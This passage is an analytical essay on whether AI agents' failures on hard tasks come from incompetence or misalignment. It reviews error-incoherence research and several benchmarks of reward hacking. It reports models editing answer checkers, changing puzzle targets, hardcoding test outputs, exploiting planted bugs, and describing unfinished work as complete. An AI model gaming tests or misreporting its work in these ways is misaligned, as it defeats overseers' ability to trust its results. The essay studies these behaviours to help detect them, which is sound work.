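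The categories a study uses for failures can blur this distinction. HORIZON has seven, and none is for an agent that remembers an instruction and disregards it, so the judge would have to put such a run in another category. Few of these runs can be under catastrophic forgetting, because that category and false assumptions together make up only about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. More could be among the instruction failures, which make up 17% of Claude's total. SWE-Marathon's categories can hide incompetence instead, because a failed run with any sign of cheating is counted as cheating, even if the agent also wrote code that didn't work.

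## Are failures on hard tasks scattered mistakes or consistent ones?

HORIZON showed that judging failed runs one at a time gives unreliable labels. We can instead give a system the same task many times and compare its failures. Suppose the stock-keeping firm had its agent build the inventory program thirty times. If every failed version lacked the import module, something about the agent or the task would be causing the omission consistently. If one version lacked the module, another had a broken database and a third was based on a misreading of the firm's request, the failures would look more like accidents.

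Hägele and colleagues turned this comparison into a measurement by splitting a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. *Variance* is how widely separate attempts scatter around that average. Together they make up the total:

error = bias² + variance.

*Error incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error.

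It lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians usually apply this split to a model trained repeatedly from scratch. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the randomness in how it writes answers. On some tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

They associate bias with misalignment, in which a system consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, and variance with being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. If they are right, high error incoherence on hard tasks would support the incompetence excuse.

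### What the measure counts

In an invented example, a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. The example uses the Brier score, the paper's squared-error version of the measure. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An attempt's error is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the correct one, which is 2 for any wrong answer.

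Suppose a model picks the correct answer, A, in 90% of attempts and B in the other 10%. Its average error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and the error incoherence is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
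| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C and D equally often | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.2 | 0.93 |

Random guessing scores only 0.5, because the average of many guesses is still far from the correct answer. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues say a score of 1 means errors are random. But under squared error, a model can score close to 1 on a question only if it usually answers correctly.

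When failures are rare, error incoherence barely distinguishes a consistent error from a scattered one. The model that sometimes picks B makes only one kind of mistake, yet it scores 0.9. A model that fails just as often but spreads its mistakes over three options scores 0.93. If a model gives the same wrong answer in a share *q* of its attempts and is otherwise right, it scores 1 − *q*. An agent that sent the firm the same false report in 1% of attempts at a project would score 0.99.

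The paper's main results use another version, based on KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With all-or-nothing answers and the paper's settings, random guessing would score about 0.93 on this version, and the model that picks B a tenth of the time would score almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues report that the versions gave qualitatively similar results.

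For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. If the agent's code passes a test with probability *p*, the error incoherence on that test is *p*. Across many tests, it is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. Knowing that chance would help a firm decide whether to run its agent again. But an agent that failed a test through the same shortcut each time would get the same score as one that failed it equally often through many different bugs.

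### Longer reasoning, less predictable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered hard science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and safety questions on subjects such as self-preservation. They also fixed faults in real software projects (SWE-bench). Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For GPQA and MMLU, the main results for the Claude and OpenAI models come from a format in which the model gave a probability for every answer option, so it could express doubt without having to guess.

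The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all these settings, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. For some safety questions, they removed the answer options and measured how much the written answers differed in meaning. Those answers also varied more when the reasoning was longer, but without a correct answer, the researchers could not compare the variance with bias. They also selected a multiple-choice example for its unusually high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every attempt.

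Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so longer reasoning usually meant a harder question. Human difficulty ratings for the GPQA questions were not clearly related to reasoning length, but different models tended to reason longest about the same questions. Length therefore seems to reflect what is hard for models, which makes it a closer measure of relative difficulty than human ratings are.

Arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee this result. On a single question, a model that fails more often has lower error incoherence than one that fails less often, if both spread their wrong answers over the options in the same way. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, calls the result obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes but no more misalignment, so the share of error due to mistakes has to rise. But this argument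 treats all variance as mistakes and all bias as misalignment.

A better explanation is that the model becomes uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 easy questions, it always gets the same 98 right and the same 2 wrong because of a misconception. Its error incoherence is 0. On 100 hard questions, it might get each one right half the time and spread its wrong answers evenly, which raises its error incoherence to 0.67. Its aim is the same in both cases, but on the hard questions it is partly guessing instead of answering from settled beliefs.

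To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error incoherence, meaning their mistakes were less consistent. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern. The researchers call this natural overthinking.

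The questions themselves could still cause the variation in answers. Some questions might appear to have one answer after brief reasoning but several defensible answers after longer reasoning, so anyone who reasoned about them at length would give more varied answers. A model might also reason for longer because it is unsure in that attempt, just as the agents in SWE-Marathon may have repeated tool calls because they were already stuck.

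Another experiment in the paper supports this last explanation. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If reasoning at length caused scattered answers, a larger budget should have made them more scattered. Spontaneous overthinking may therefore be a symptom of trouble. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves, but they found no clear pattern when they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning.

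Ensembling, or averaging several answers, reduced error incoherence far more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers cuts the total error by 45% and lowers error incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Averaging doesn't remove the mistakes a model makes consistently, which is also why voting can't fix a move that a model usually gets wrong. Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling is impractical for many agents, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. The inventory firm could average thirty demand forecasts before ordering, but it couldn't take back an order it had already sent to a supplier.

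### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

The evidence about model size is weaker. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Error incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest. Results for the Gemma3 and Llama3 families also depended on difficulty, but Llama3 showed no rise in incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions.

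Some of the fall on easy questions might come from errors in the tests. The calculation assumes that every official answer is correct, so if one is wrong, a strong model that always gives the true answer counts as consistently mistaken, which adds to its measured bias.

The paper's claim that more intelligent systems are "often more incoherent" also relies on a survey that one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. He recruited 14 researchers to help test his "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that smarter agents behave less coherently. They listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Some ranked the list by intelligence and others by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. In every category, the smarter entities ranked as less coherent.

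Sohl-Dickstein called this survey a pilot study, and its participants disagreed widely about coherence. He noted that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. He also pointed out that a smarter agent could be less coherent but still more effective. An agent with ten times the ability that applied half as large a share of it to its goal would be five times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey weak evidence about catastrophic risk and suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

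The paper's remaining evidence about size comes from very small models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model then followed its own steps from thousands of starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

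RobertM objects that a model can show bias because it is unable to do better, which is different from lacking the "propensity" to do what was asked. The smallest models got stuck because they could no longer follow the correct path, and nothing suggests they were pursuing a different goal. Their failures counted as bias because they were consistent, but they were still failures of competence. One of the paper's authors replied that this distinction was confusing and asked whether RobertM meant "intention". But Christiano's definition of alignment depends on this difference between what a system can do and what it is trying to do.

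The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated attempts. The models always chose the most likely next symbol, so each model would take the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points.

RobertM argues that in most of the experiments error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew, and points out that it fell in four of Gemma3's five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three settings in the paper's main figure on size. Those two settings are the survey, which did not measure errors, and the small optimisers. The tests of real language models gave mixed results, and the revised blog post now calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent".

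### The industrial accident forecast

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their hypothetical example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that variance tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, and that people will give capable systems longer and more complex tasks.

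They also argue that training a system to pursue one goal consistently is hard because such systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. RobertM replies by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which notes that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those. One author accepts this and says it is the point, since developers have to work for nearly every useful property. Developers do work hard to make agents finish long tasks, but the author answers that this work reduces total error and does not meaningfully push the balance between bias and variance either way.

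The forecast has an important exception for badly specified training objectives. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's departures from its training objective and differences between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, but they worry that it will come to dominate when objectives are badly specified, because more capable models will make fewer errors of every other kind. They therefore recommend more research on *reward hacking*, in which a system satisfies a task's test or score without doing what the task was for. The inventory agent's empty module would be an example if graders had rewarded the agent for work that looked complete. The paper's results can't show how common such failures are, because its tasks mostly avoided the conditions that produce them.

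Much of the dispute concerns the word "incoherence". RobertM imagines a powerful model whose tiny remaining error is almost all variance. It would score as highly incoherent, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. One author replied that this would be a better position because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to stay consistent across copies or over time. That is reassuring if serious harm requires many actions toward the same goal, but much less so if a single action is enough, as it might be for an agent that controls a firm's bank account.

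In another reply, an author agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The measure doesn't show how many errors a model makes, or whether errors within a single attempt are connected, as they are in self-conditioning. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

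The blog post changed accordingly. It now uses the term "error incoherence" in most places and explains that the measure describes the makeup of errors, not their number. It calls the results "a piece of evidence" for the industrial-accident forecast instead of "evidence". A conclusion headed "This shifts alignment priorities" became a recommendation to worry relatively more about reward hacking. The authors still defend the forecast, mainly because of the link between longer reasoning and more scattered errors, which they call their most robust finding.

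### What scattered failures are evidence of

Variance is some evidence of a competence failure. A capable system with a wrong aim would usually know the best way to achieve it and would have little reason to act differently each time, while a merely confused system has no such reason to be consistent. A commenter on RobertM's post makes this argument and gives the example of a game-playing AI that had learned to travel to the right instead of collecting a coin, and made that error reliably.

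But a system can also pursue a wrong aim in varied ways. Suppose the inventory agent aims only to make the program look finished. It might leave out the import module in one attempt, the access controls in another and the backups in a third, whichever was hardest to check that time. A measure based on the finished programs would record scattered failures, although they all served the same aim. Another commenter notes that unpredictability can be the best strategy, as it is for a poker player who bluffs at irregular intervals.

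RobertM complains that the paper "basically assumes away" systems that deliberately hide a wrong aim. An author replied that such systems fit the framework well, since they would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome and so have high bias. That is true if researchers test them in situations where they misbehave. But a system that behaved well whenever it might be under test would show researchers hardly any deliberate errors. The remaining errors would be accidental and could easily be scattered.

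Error incoherence also combines different kinds of scattered failure in one number. An agent might lose track of an instruction that the firm gave hours earlier, or it might never open the file that would have warned it of a problem. Both add to variance, but repeating the instruction helps only with the first, and training the agent to look for missing information helps with the second. An agent might also understand two conflicting instructions but resolve the conflict differently each time, which might not be a competence failure.

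Bias is even harder to interpret, because ignorance often produces consistent errors. If the agent has never seen the defunct supplier's record format, it may misread the same field in all thirty attempts. It would then have an error incoherence of 0 on that part of the task, even though it was trying its best. An agent that had learned to skip whatever the graders didn't check could get the same score. To tell the two apart, the firm would have to find out whether the agent could read the format when it had a reason to.

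The firm usually has only one failed program to examine. The average of a single attempt is the attempt itself, so the variance is zero whatever went wrong. Even if variance made up 90% of the agent's error in earlier tests on similar projects, that wouldn't mean the latest failure had a 90% chance of being an honest mistake. The model that picks B a tenth of the time also has an error incoherence of 0.9, and it gives the same wrong answer every time it fails.

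## Does difficulty also make AI systems cheat?

Difficulty causes more honest failures, which makes incompetence a plausible excuse. But in several experiments harder tasks also led to more reward hacking, so a task's difficulty doesn't prove that a failure was honest.

Difficulty might lead an agent to cheat because, on a hard task, honest work can be less likely than a shortcut to be rewarded in training. Suppose graders overlook an empty import module 60% of the time. If the agent could write a working module 90% of the time, honest work would be rewarded more often. If the old records were in such an odd format that it could do so only 30% of the time, leaving the module empty would be rewarded twice as often as honest work. Training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded, so the agent could learn to take shortcuts on hard tasks without ever calculating these odds.

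Difficulty can also change *u*. Work on harder tasks is often harder to check, so a shortcut is less likely to be caught. But if faking the result also takes skill, a system may fail at both the shortcut and the honest attempt when the task is harder.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of three games. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a simulated file system to use while playing. They hid the solution in it and left an exploitable bug in the game's code. Software recorded each time a model opened the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to infer cheating from a transcript.

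The games were Wordle, the Towers of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The researchers made them harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. Each model played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate comes from only ten games and has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the trend is more informative than the individual rates.

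Harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle also take more moves, which gives a model more time to look around the file system. Wordle is a better test of the effect of difficulty because its hard version allows fewer guesses. The researchers illustrate the effect with Wordle, where the same model reasoned differently in an easy game and a hard one.

Pressure to win mattered much less than difficulty. Claude and Gemini even hacked less when they were told the stakes were higher, for example that their existence depended on winning. This fits the calculation above, since a bigger prize raises the value of honest play and of the shortcut by the same factor. Forbidding hacking reduced it in every model but didn't eliminate it.

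Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A long project could therefore lead to more cheating even if no part of it is hard, because the agent has more time to find a shortcut and more chances to reuse it.

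*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It asked seven agents to build statistical models from tables of data. The agents tried to raise their score on a public test, and the researchers then scored them on a hidden one. In two of the three tasks, the public test contained rows closely related to ones the agents already had, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. Doing so raised the public score but didn't help on the hidden test. In the third task, the answers were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50%.

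Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The overall rate fell as the tables grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest this is because honest modelling is easier with more data. With 100 rows, an agent had to estimate the effects of 50 columns from only 80 training rows. But the rate did not follow this pattern in the task where related rows came from the same source, perhaps because looking up the answer was still the easiest way to get a high score.

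The coin-flip task complicates this explanation. It was impossible to do honestly, yet it produced the least hacking, at 16.3%. This may be partly because the judges did not count reading the test answers as hacking if the final solution didn't depend on them. The judges also disagreed most about this task, with one finding hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

Kimi's low overall rate is less reassuring than it looks because the model logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. A system that barely attempts a task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so incompetence can make a system look better aligned than it is.

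Some of this behaviour may not count as cheating. In half the runs, the instructions were to get the best public score, with no mention of validity, so an agent that looked up related rows was arguably doing what it was told. In the other half, the instructions included a warning against such shortcuts, but the rate of this behaviour fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents also showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as hacking, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy and may not have recognised that it was wrong.

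### Longer programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in software. The researchers gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see the tests that checked one feature at a time, but not the tests that combined features as a real user would. An agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones would have a "reward hacking gap" of 28 points.

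The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, because an agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, but size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps.

At least some of this was cheating. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs, which nobody could write by accident. But a large gap can also come from ordinary bugs. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that bugs can make a program pass its visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so they don't treat this pattern as proof of hacking.

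SpecBench's design makes innocent gaps more likely on long tasks. The shortest group of tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the longest averaged 54, despite involving about nine times as much code. An honest agent would therefore get far less warning of its mistakes on the longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues also note that the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of features. For example, ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

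More capable models had smaller gaps, though even the best still had one. We should expect this if the gap mostly reflects a lack of skill, but it also fits the idea that models cheat less when honest work is more likely to succeed. Either way, we can rely less on passing visible tests when a project is long, but the gaps alone are weak evidence that longer projects make agents cheat.

With the help of an AI judge, Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs and found at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit in 13.8% of them. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. The attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 projects. The benchmark's defences caught every submission with such a workaround that the audit identified, so none earned a reward. The true rates may be higher, because the audit would miss cheating that left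 no trace.

The attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same project, so a shortcut can be attractive even when its chance of success is modest. In one run, an agent writing a compiler gave up on the harder language features after about 500 steps and started producing output to match the visible tests. It seems to have reached the limits of its ability before it began to cheat, so an accurate explanation of the failure would include both limited ability and cheating.

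All 20 projects in SWE-Marathon are very hard, so it can't show whether agents would cheat less on easier ones. But difficulty alone doesn't explain cheating, since GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 52 of 200 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 1 of 200 on the same projects.

A model's record in one setting also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. When Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. The inventory firm shouldn't assume that an agent that was honest about its web page will also be honest about its database.

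### Less cheating on harder problems

Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite pattern in small open models. They trained the models on a puzzle that involves combining several numbers to reach a target. A model could edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the answer, so it could pass without solving the puzzle. Many of the models learned to cheat this way. Most of those had first been trained on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, only 1.2% of which involved cheating.

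In one run, a model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, then altered the checker to accept any answer. Another model got stuck on the same puzzle and changed the target to 175, a number it could reach. But the puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. Both models failed to find it, which was a competence failure, and then disguised the failure instead of reporting it.

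These runs seem to support a link between difficulty and cheating, but the results on new problems do not. The researchers gave the trained models two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset, along with a few of the tests for each problem. They then used another AI model to look for hacking in the solutions that passed.

| Model after training | Hacking rate on HumanEval | Hacking rate on LeetCodeDataset |
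|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The fall in these rates is more striking because the researchers divided the number of hacks by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. Harder problems should reduce honest passes, which would raise the rate if the number of hacks stayed the same. Suppose a model has 50 honest passes and 30 hacks on a hundred easy problems, a rate of 38%. If it has only 25 honest passes on a hundred hard problems, a rate of 14% means it has about four hacks.

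Khalifa and colleagues think the harder problems were also harder to hack. If so, *u* fell along with *s*. They did not test this explanation, and the two sets of problems may differ in other ways. The models were also small, and their training had taught them to cheat at a different task. Still, the result shows that harder tasks don't always produce more cheating. Difficulty seems most likely to encourage cheating when the shortcut stays easy. This is common in delegated work, where an agent can claim in one sentence that it has finished.

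### Overselling unfinished work

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research is mainly about false claims of this kind. In his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often stopped early, played down problems and presented incomplete work as finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a computer to check. They tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader wouldn't immediately notice the omission.

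One of Greenblatt's examples closely resembles the inventory program. He asked Opus 4.5 to restructure some code to handle interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had restructured the code, it said it had not.

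Greenblatt also saw outright cheating, and on a few kinds of task it happened in well over half of the runs. It was much more common when a task was very hard and had no clear automatic score. It was also more common when the shortcut resembled a legitimate step. For example, an agent may have good reason to simulate part of a system while it works on the rest, but then present the simulated result as real.

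He qualifies this account in two ways. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on work unlike the ordinary programming most people use them for, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in closely supervised sessions. He also can't always tell an alignment problem from a lack of ability. When a model relaxed the conditions of a hard task without saying so, for instance, he thought it had partly misunderstood them and partly learned that it could get away with not checking.

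His comparison of the two models illustrates how the delegation frontier can affect cheating. Opus 4.6 left work badly incomplete less often, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window. But he saw it cheat much more, possibly because he started giving it harder tasks when it came out. One user's impressions aren't enough to establish the cause, but a test on a fixed set of tasks would not have shown any effect of the move to harder ones.

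Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that developers will greatly reduce these particular problems within a year, even on tasks as hard for the new systems as his were for Opus 4.6. But he guesses that misalignment will remain more common near the limits of what AI systems can do, and thinks it very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. This extends the argument about persistent incompetence to misalignment.

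### Incompetence that comes from training

An agent may also look incompetent because training taught it to pursue the wrong goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* uses the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would prevent the first kind of accident but make the second more likely.

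The essay applies the same reasoning to made-up answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so training on such a test rewards guessing. If each wrong answer instead lost *w* points, a guess with a chance *p* of being right would score *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With a one-point penalty, guessing would beat "I don't know" only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

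Greenblatt suspects that something similar causes overselling. If graders penalised visible failures but often missed omissions, models would have learned to leave out the parts they were likely to get wrong. This is one possible explanation for the empty import module.

A reader of the essay on incompetence objected that it stretches the word "misalignment", because if every departure from what people want counts, so does every bug in ordinary software. The criticism is fair for some of the essay's examples. The essay concedes that a programming agent may sincerely try to help and still not understand that an app for teaching children to read shouldn't have written instructions. Under Christiano's definition, this mistake is a competence failure.

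The Codex paper's test gives a clearer answer about guessing. If a model can tell that it doesn't know something and can say so, it is misaligned if it guesses when its user would rather it said "I don't know". If it can't tell, the made-up answer is an honest mistake. The same distinction applies to overselling, because an agent can report unfinished work as finished without realising it isn't.

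There is good evidence that agents are bad at judging their own work. In SWE-Marathon, nearly every analysed failure involved some weakness in the agent's own testing. Greenblatt also describes reviewer agents that accepted exaggerated reports from the agents they were checking, sometimes after he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. If a reviewer repeats a false claim because it believes it, the reviewer has made an honest mistake, whatever the first agent intended.

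But failed self-assessment doesn't explain everything. When Greenblatt asked a model about unfinished work, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't finished, so it had access to that information. In another case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, but the model told him the job was done. When he asked later, it knew about the errors. An agent that was merely bad at judging its work should also underrate it sometimes, but he almost never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its work.

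Even a quick admission is imperfect evidence that the agent already knew its work was unfinished. The question may prompt a new check. It may also act as a hint, since Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for problems as a sign that there was one. The firm could test for this by asking the same question about several programs, some finished and some not. If the agent says they're all unfinished, its admissions mean little. If it answers correctly each time, it can assess its work when asked, and the firm has to explain why it doesn't do so before reporting success. The agent may have a habit of not checking, which more careful instructions might fix, or training may have taught it that checking isn't worthwhile.

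### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also affects measurements of what a system can do. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts those attempts as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

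The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The spread is large partly because METR has few long tasks, so a handful of disputed results on them can shift the fitted curve substantially.

None of the scoring rules directly measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have completed the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may have been unable to do. If models cheat more on harder tasks, leaving those attempts out makes the model look more capable than it is, because many of them would otherwise have been honest failures. To measure honest ability better, METR would have to close off the shortcuts and run the same tasks again.

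The choice affects whether difficulty can explain a model's failure. In the illustrative formula from earlier, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon succeeds on 22% of 40-hour projects, compared with 64% for a 71-hour horizon and 87% for a 270-hour horizon. If GPT-5.6 Sol fails a 40-hour project, the failure is therefore expected on the first estimate and surprising on the last. Someone who says the project was too hard for the model is relying on a judgement about which of its earlier results were achieved without cheating.

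## When does difficulty excuse a particular failure?

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fails through misalignment in 2% of its runs and through honest mistakes in 1% of the rest. In 1,000 runs, it will have 20 misaligned failures and about 10 honest ones, so any one failure has a 67% chance of being misaligned. If the work gets harder and honest mistakes ruin 40% of the other runs, there will be 392 honest failures and still 20 misaligned ones, and the chance falls to 5%.

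| Work | Misaligned failures in 1,000 runs | Honest failures in 1,000 runs | Chance that a given failure is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Hard | 20 | 392 | 5% |
| Hard, with more misalignment | 100 | 360 | 22% |

The last row covers the case where agents also cheat more on hard tasks, as several experiments suggest they do. If misalignment rises to 10% of runs, misaligned failures are five times as common as on the easy tasks, but a given failure is only a third as likely to be misaligned.

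Difficulty is therefore a good reason to suspect each failure less, but it doesn't reduce the number of misaligned ones, and it can make them harder to find. If the stock-keeping firm has time to investigate ten failures, about seven from the easy work will be misaligned. On the hard work, with the same 20 misaligned runs, there is a 61% chance that all ten will be honest mistakes, and the firm might conclude that its agent has no alignment problem.

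Longer tasks can also produce more misaligned runs without any change in how the agent behaves at each step. If an agent has a 0.01% chance per step of doing something its user has forbidden, it has a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and a 39% chance in 5,000. The length of the task explains why a forbidden act became more likely, but it doesn't make the act an honest mistake.

To account for evidence about a particular run, the firm should use Bayes' theorem and multiply the starting odds of misalignment by how many times more common that evidence is in misaligned failures than in honest ones. On the hard work, the odds start at 20 to 392. Suppose the agent falsely reports success in 90% of its misaligned failures and 10% of its honest ones. A false report then makes the odds nine times higher, which raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to 31%. But agents are often bad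 at checking their own work. If 60% of honest failures also came with a false report, such a report would raise the chance only to 7%.

The firm can ask five questions about a failed run:

1. Does the agent succeed at other tasks of the same difficulty and length?
2. What happens when it attempts the same task again?
3. Where was the first decisive error?
4. Do the errors tend to make the work look successful?
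5. Was the part that went wrong hard in itself?

### Comparing a failure with other attempts

If an agent usually succeeds at similar tasks of equal difficulty, inability is a less likely explanation for a particular failure. To judge the empty import module, the firm could have the agent write twenty other import modules, for record formats just as odd and in projects just as long. If the agent fails at most of them, it probably couldn't write this one either. If it succeeds at nineteen, it has the skill, but at that rate it could still make an honest mistake in one project out of twenty.

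It is hard to find tasks of similar difficulty to compare. Human working time is a poor guide to difficulty, as METR's tests of GPT-5 showed. Other systems' results can help, since an agent's failure on a task that no model has ever solved is almost no evidence about its aims. The agent's own record can also mislead. It overstates the agent's ability if the agent passed the matched tasks by cheating, and understates it if the agent barely tried.

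Repeating the same task avoids the matching problem, but as the work on error incoherence showed, we often can't tell why an agent fails from whether its failures are scattered or consistent. The firm would learn more by changing one condition between attempts. It could run the project ten times after telling the agent that a programmer will test every module, and ten times without saying so. The work is equally hard each time, so if the agent writes the import module far more often when it expects a test, it was able to write it in the other runs too. The warning might also remind the agent that the module exists, so to rule this out, the firm could run ten more attempts that mention the module but no test.

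### Finding the first decisive error

A long run can contain hundreds of mistakes that the agent fixes or that don't affect the outcome. The *first decisive error* is the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. If the agent lost its notes on the import module in the third hour, and its later actions all made sense given the notes that remained, the whole failure, including the false report, is probably a competence failure.

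The best way to identify the error that caused the failure is to restart the run just before a suspected error, correct it, and let the agent continue. Because an agent's attempts vary, the firm would have to do this several times, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

Even a correct judgment that a task was too hard can mislead, because a model may make an honest mistake and then do something worse. The small models that altered the program checking their answers did so after failing to solve a number puzzle, but that failure didn't force them to cheat.

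When transcripts are too long for people to read, an AI judge has to search for the decisive error. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless steps, it will raise about 50 false alarms in a 5,000-step run. Wang and colleagues measured their AI judge's agreement with human annotators on the kind of failure, not on which step was decisive. They also point out that one run can show several kinds of failure at once, for example when a planning error stems from a forgotten constraint, so a label may be correct without identifying where the failure started.

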